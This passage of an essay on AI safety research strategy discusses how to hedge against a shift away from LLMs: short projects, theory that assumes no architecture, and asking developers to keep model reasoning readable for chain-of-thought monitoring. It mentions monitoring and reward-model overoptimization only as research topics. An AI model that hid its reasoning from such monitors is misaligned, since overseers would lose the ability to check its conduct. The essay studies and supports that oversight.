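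Short projects are another hedge. By the Lindy rule, the conditions for monitoring chains of thought are twice as likely to last one year as three. Wentworth learned a similar lesson in startups, which usually had about two years to show results but replaced most of their code within one. What they learned about their users often remained useful. He concluded that such a company should usually spend its first year on things that would still help after the code changed. A safety team could likewise publish its data and experimental designs early, since others can reuse these even if the model disappears.

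Some important problems take more than a year to solve, however, and relying on short projects works only if there is time to start new ones after the paradigm changes. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most about two years. If he is right, somebody has to prepare for that paradigm while it still looks unpromising. Shah and colleagues assume instead that general abilities won't make large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort grow, which would leave some room to test and correct their methods. They accept that progress could still be very fast in calendar time. A field that takes both possibilities seriously would put most people on current systems and a few on unlikely successors, much as the argument for spreading effort over several designs suggests.

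### Theory that assumes no architecture

A theory that assumes nothing about architecture should have a t close to 1, but it can still be useless under every paradigm. The mathematics of AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, is as valid now as it was before deep learning, but it doesn't tell a developer how to train a safer chatbot. Under the formula, research that keeps all of a very small value may be worth less than research that keeps a third of a large one.

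Some safety researchers share this concern. "Overly theoretical argumentation" was among the mistakes that interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* named most often. The interviews included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for theoretical work and which many participants criticised, so they largely omit the opposing view.

Theory has been more useful when researchers could test it on the systems of their day. Goodhart's law, for example, doesn't depend on any architecture, but by itself it is only a warning. Gao and colleagues made it quantitative by measuring how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before further optimization stops helping. Noether's theorem is similar, since she proved it for the physics of her time. A good way to avoid empty theory is to ask what the theory predicts about a current model and what result would be evidence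 against it.

### Asking developers to keep useful properties

All of these hedges are meant to save as much work as possible if the paradigm changes. Another option is to make the change less likely, or at least to preserve the features that safety research needs. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* lists several features of LLMs that are worth keeping. LLMs learn to speak, and learn a great deal about human values, long before they could take over, so people can talk to them and ask for their help during alignment. They also need a lot of computing power, which limits how fast anyone can develop them.

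For the monitoring project in the first row of the table, raising s by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the value kept, while raising t by 0.1 adds 0.07. Making readable reasoning last longer would therefore be slightly better than making monitoring research more transferable by the same amount. Researchers could ask developers to report how readable their models' reasoning is, as OpenAI has begun to do, and to avoid designs that hide much more of it unless the benefits are large.

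Here the burden falls on developers, who may lose speed or performance relative to competitors that ignore the request. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* notes that most alignment methods are already optional and that some developers skip them. In the exchange with Wentworth, the critic thought it would be acceptable to build superhuman AI with deep learning so that existing safety tools still applied, even if another approach were more competitive. Wentworth agreed that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen. Such requests are more likely to succeed while the alternative offers only a small advantage and companies have not yet built their products around it.
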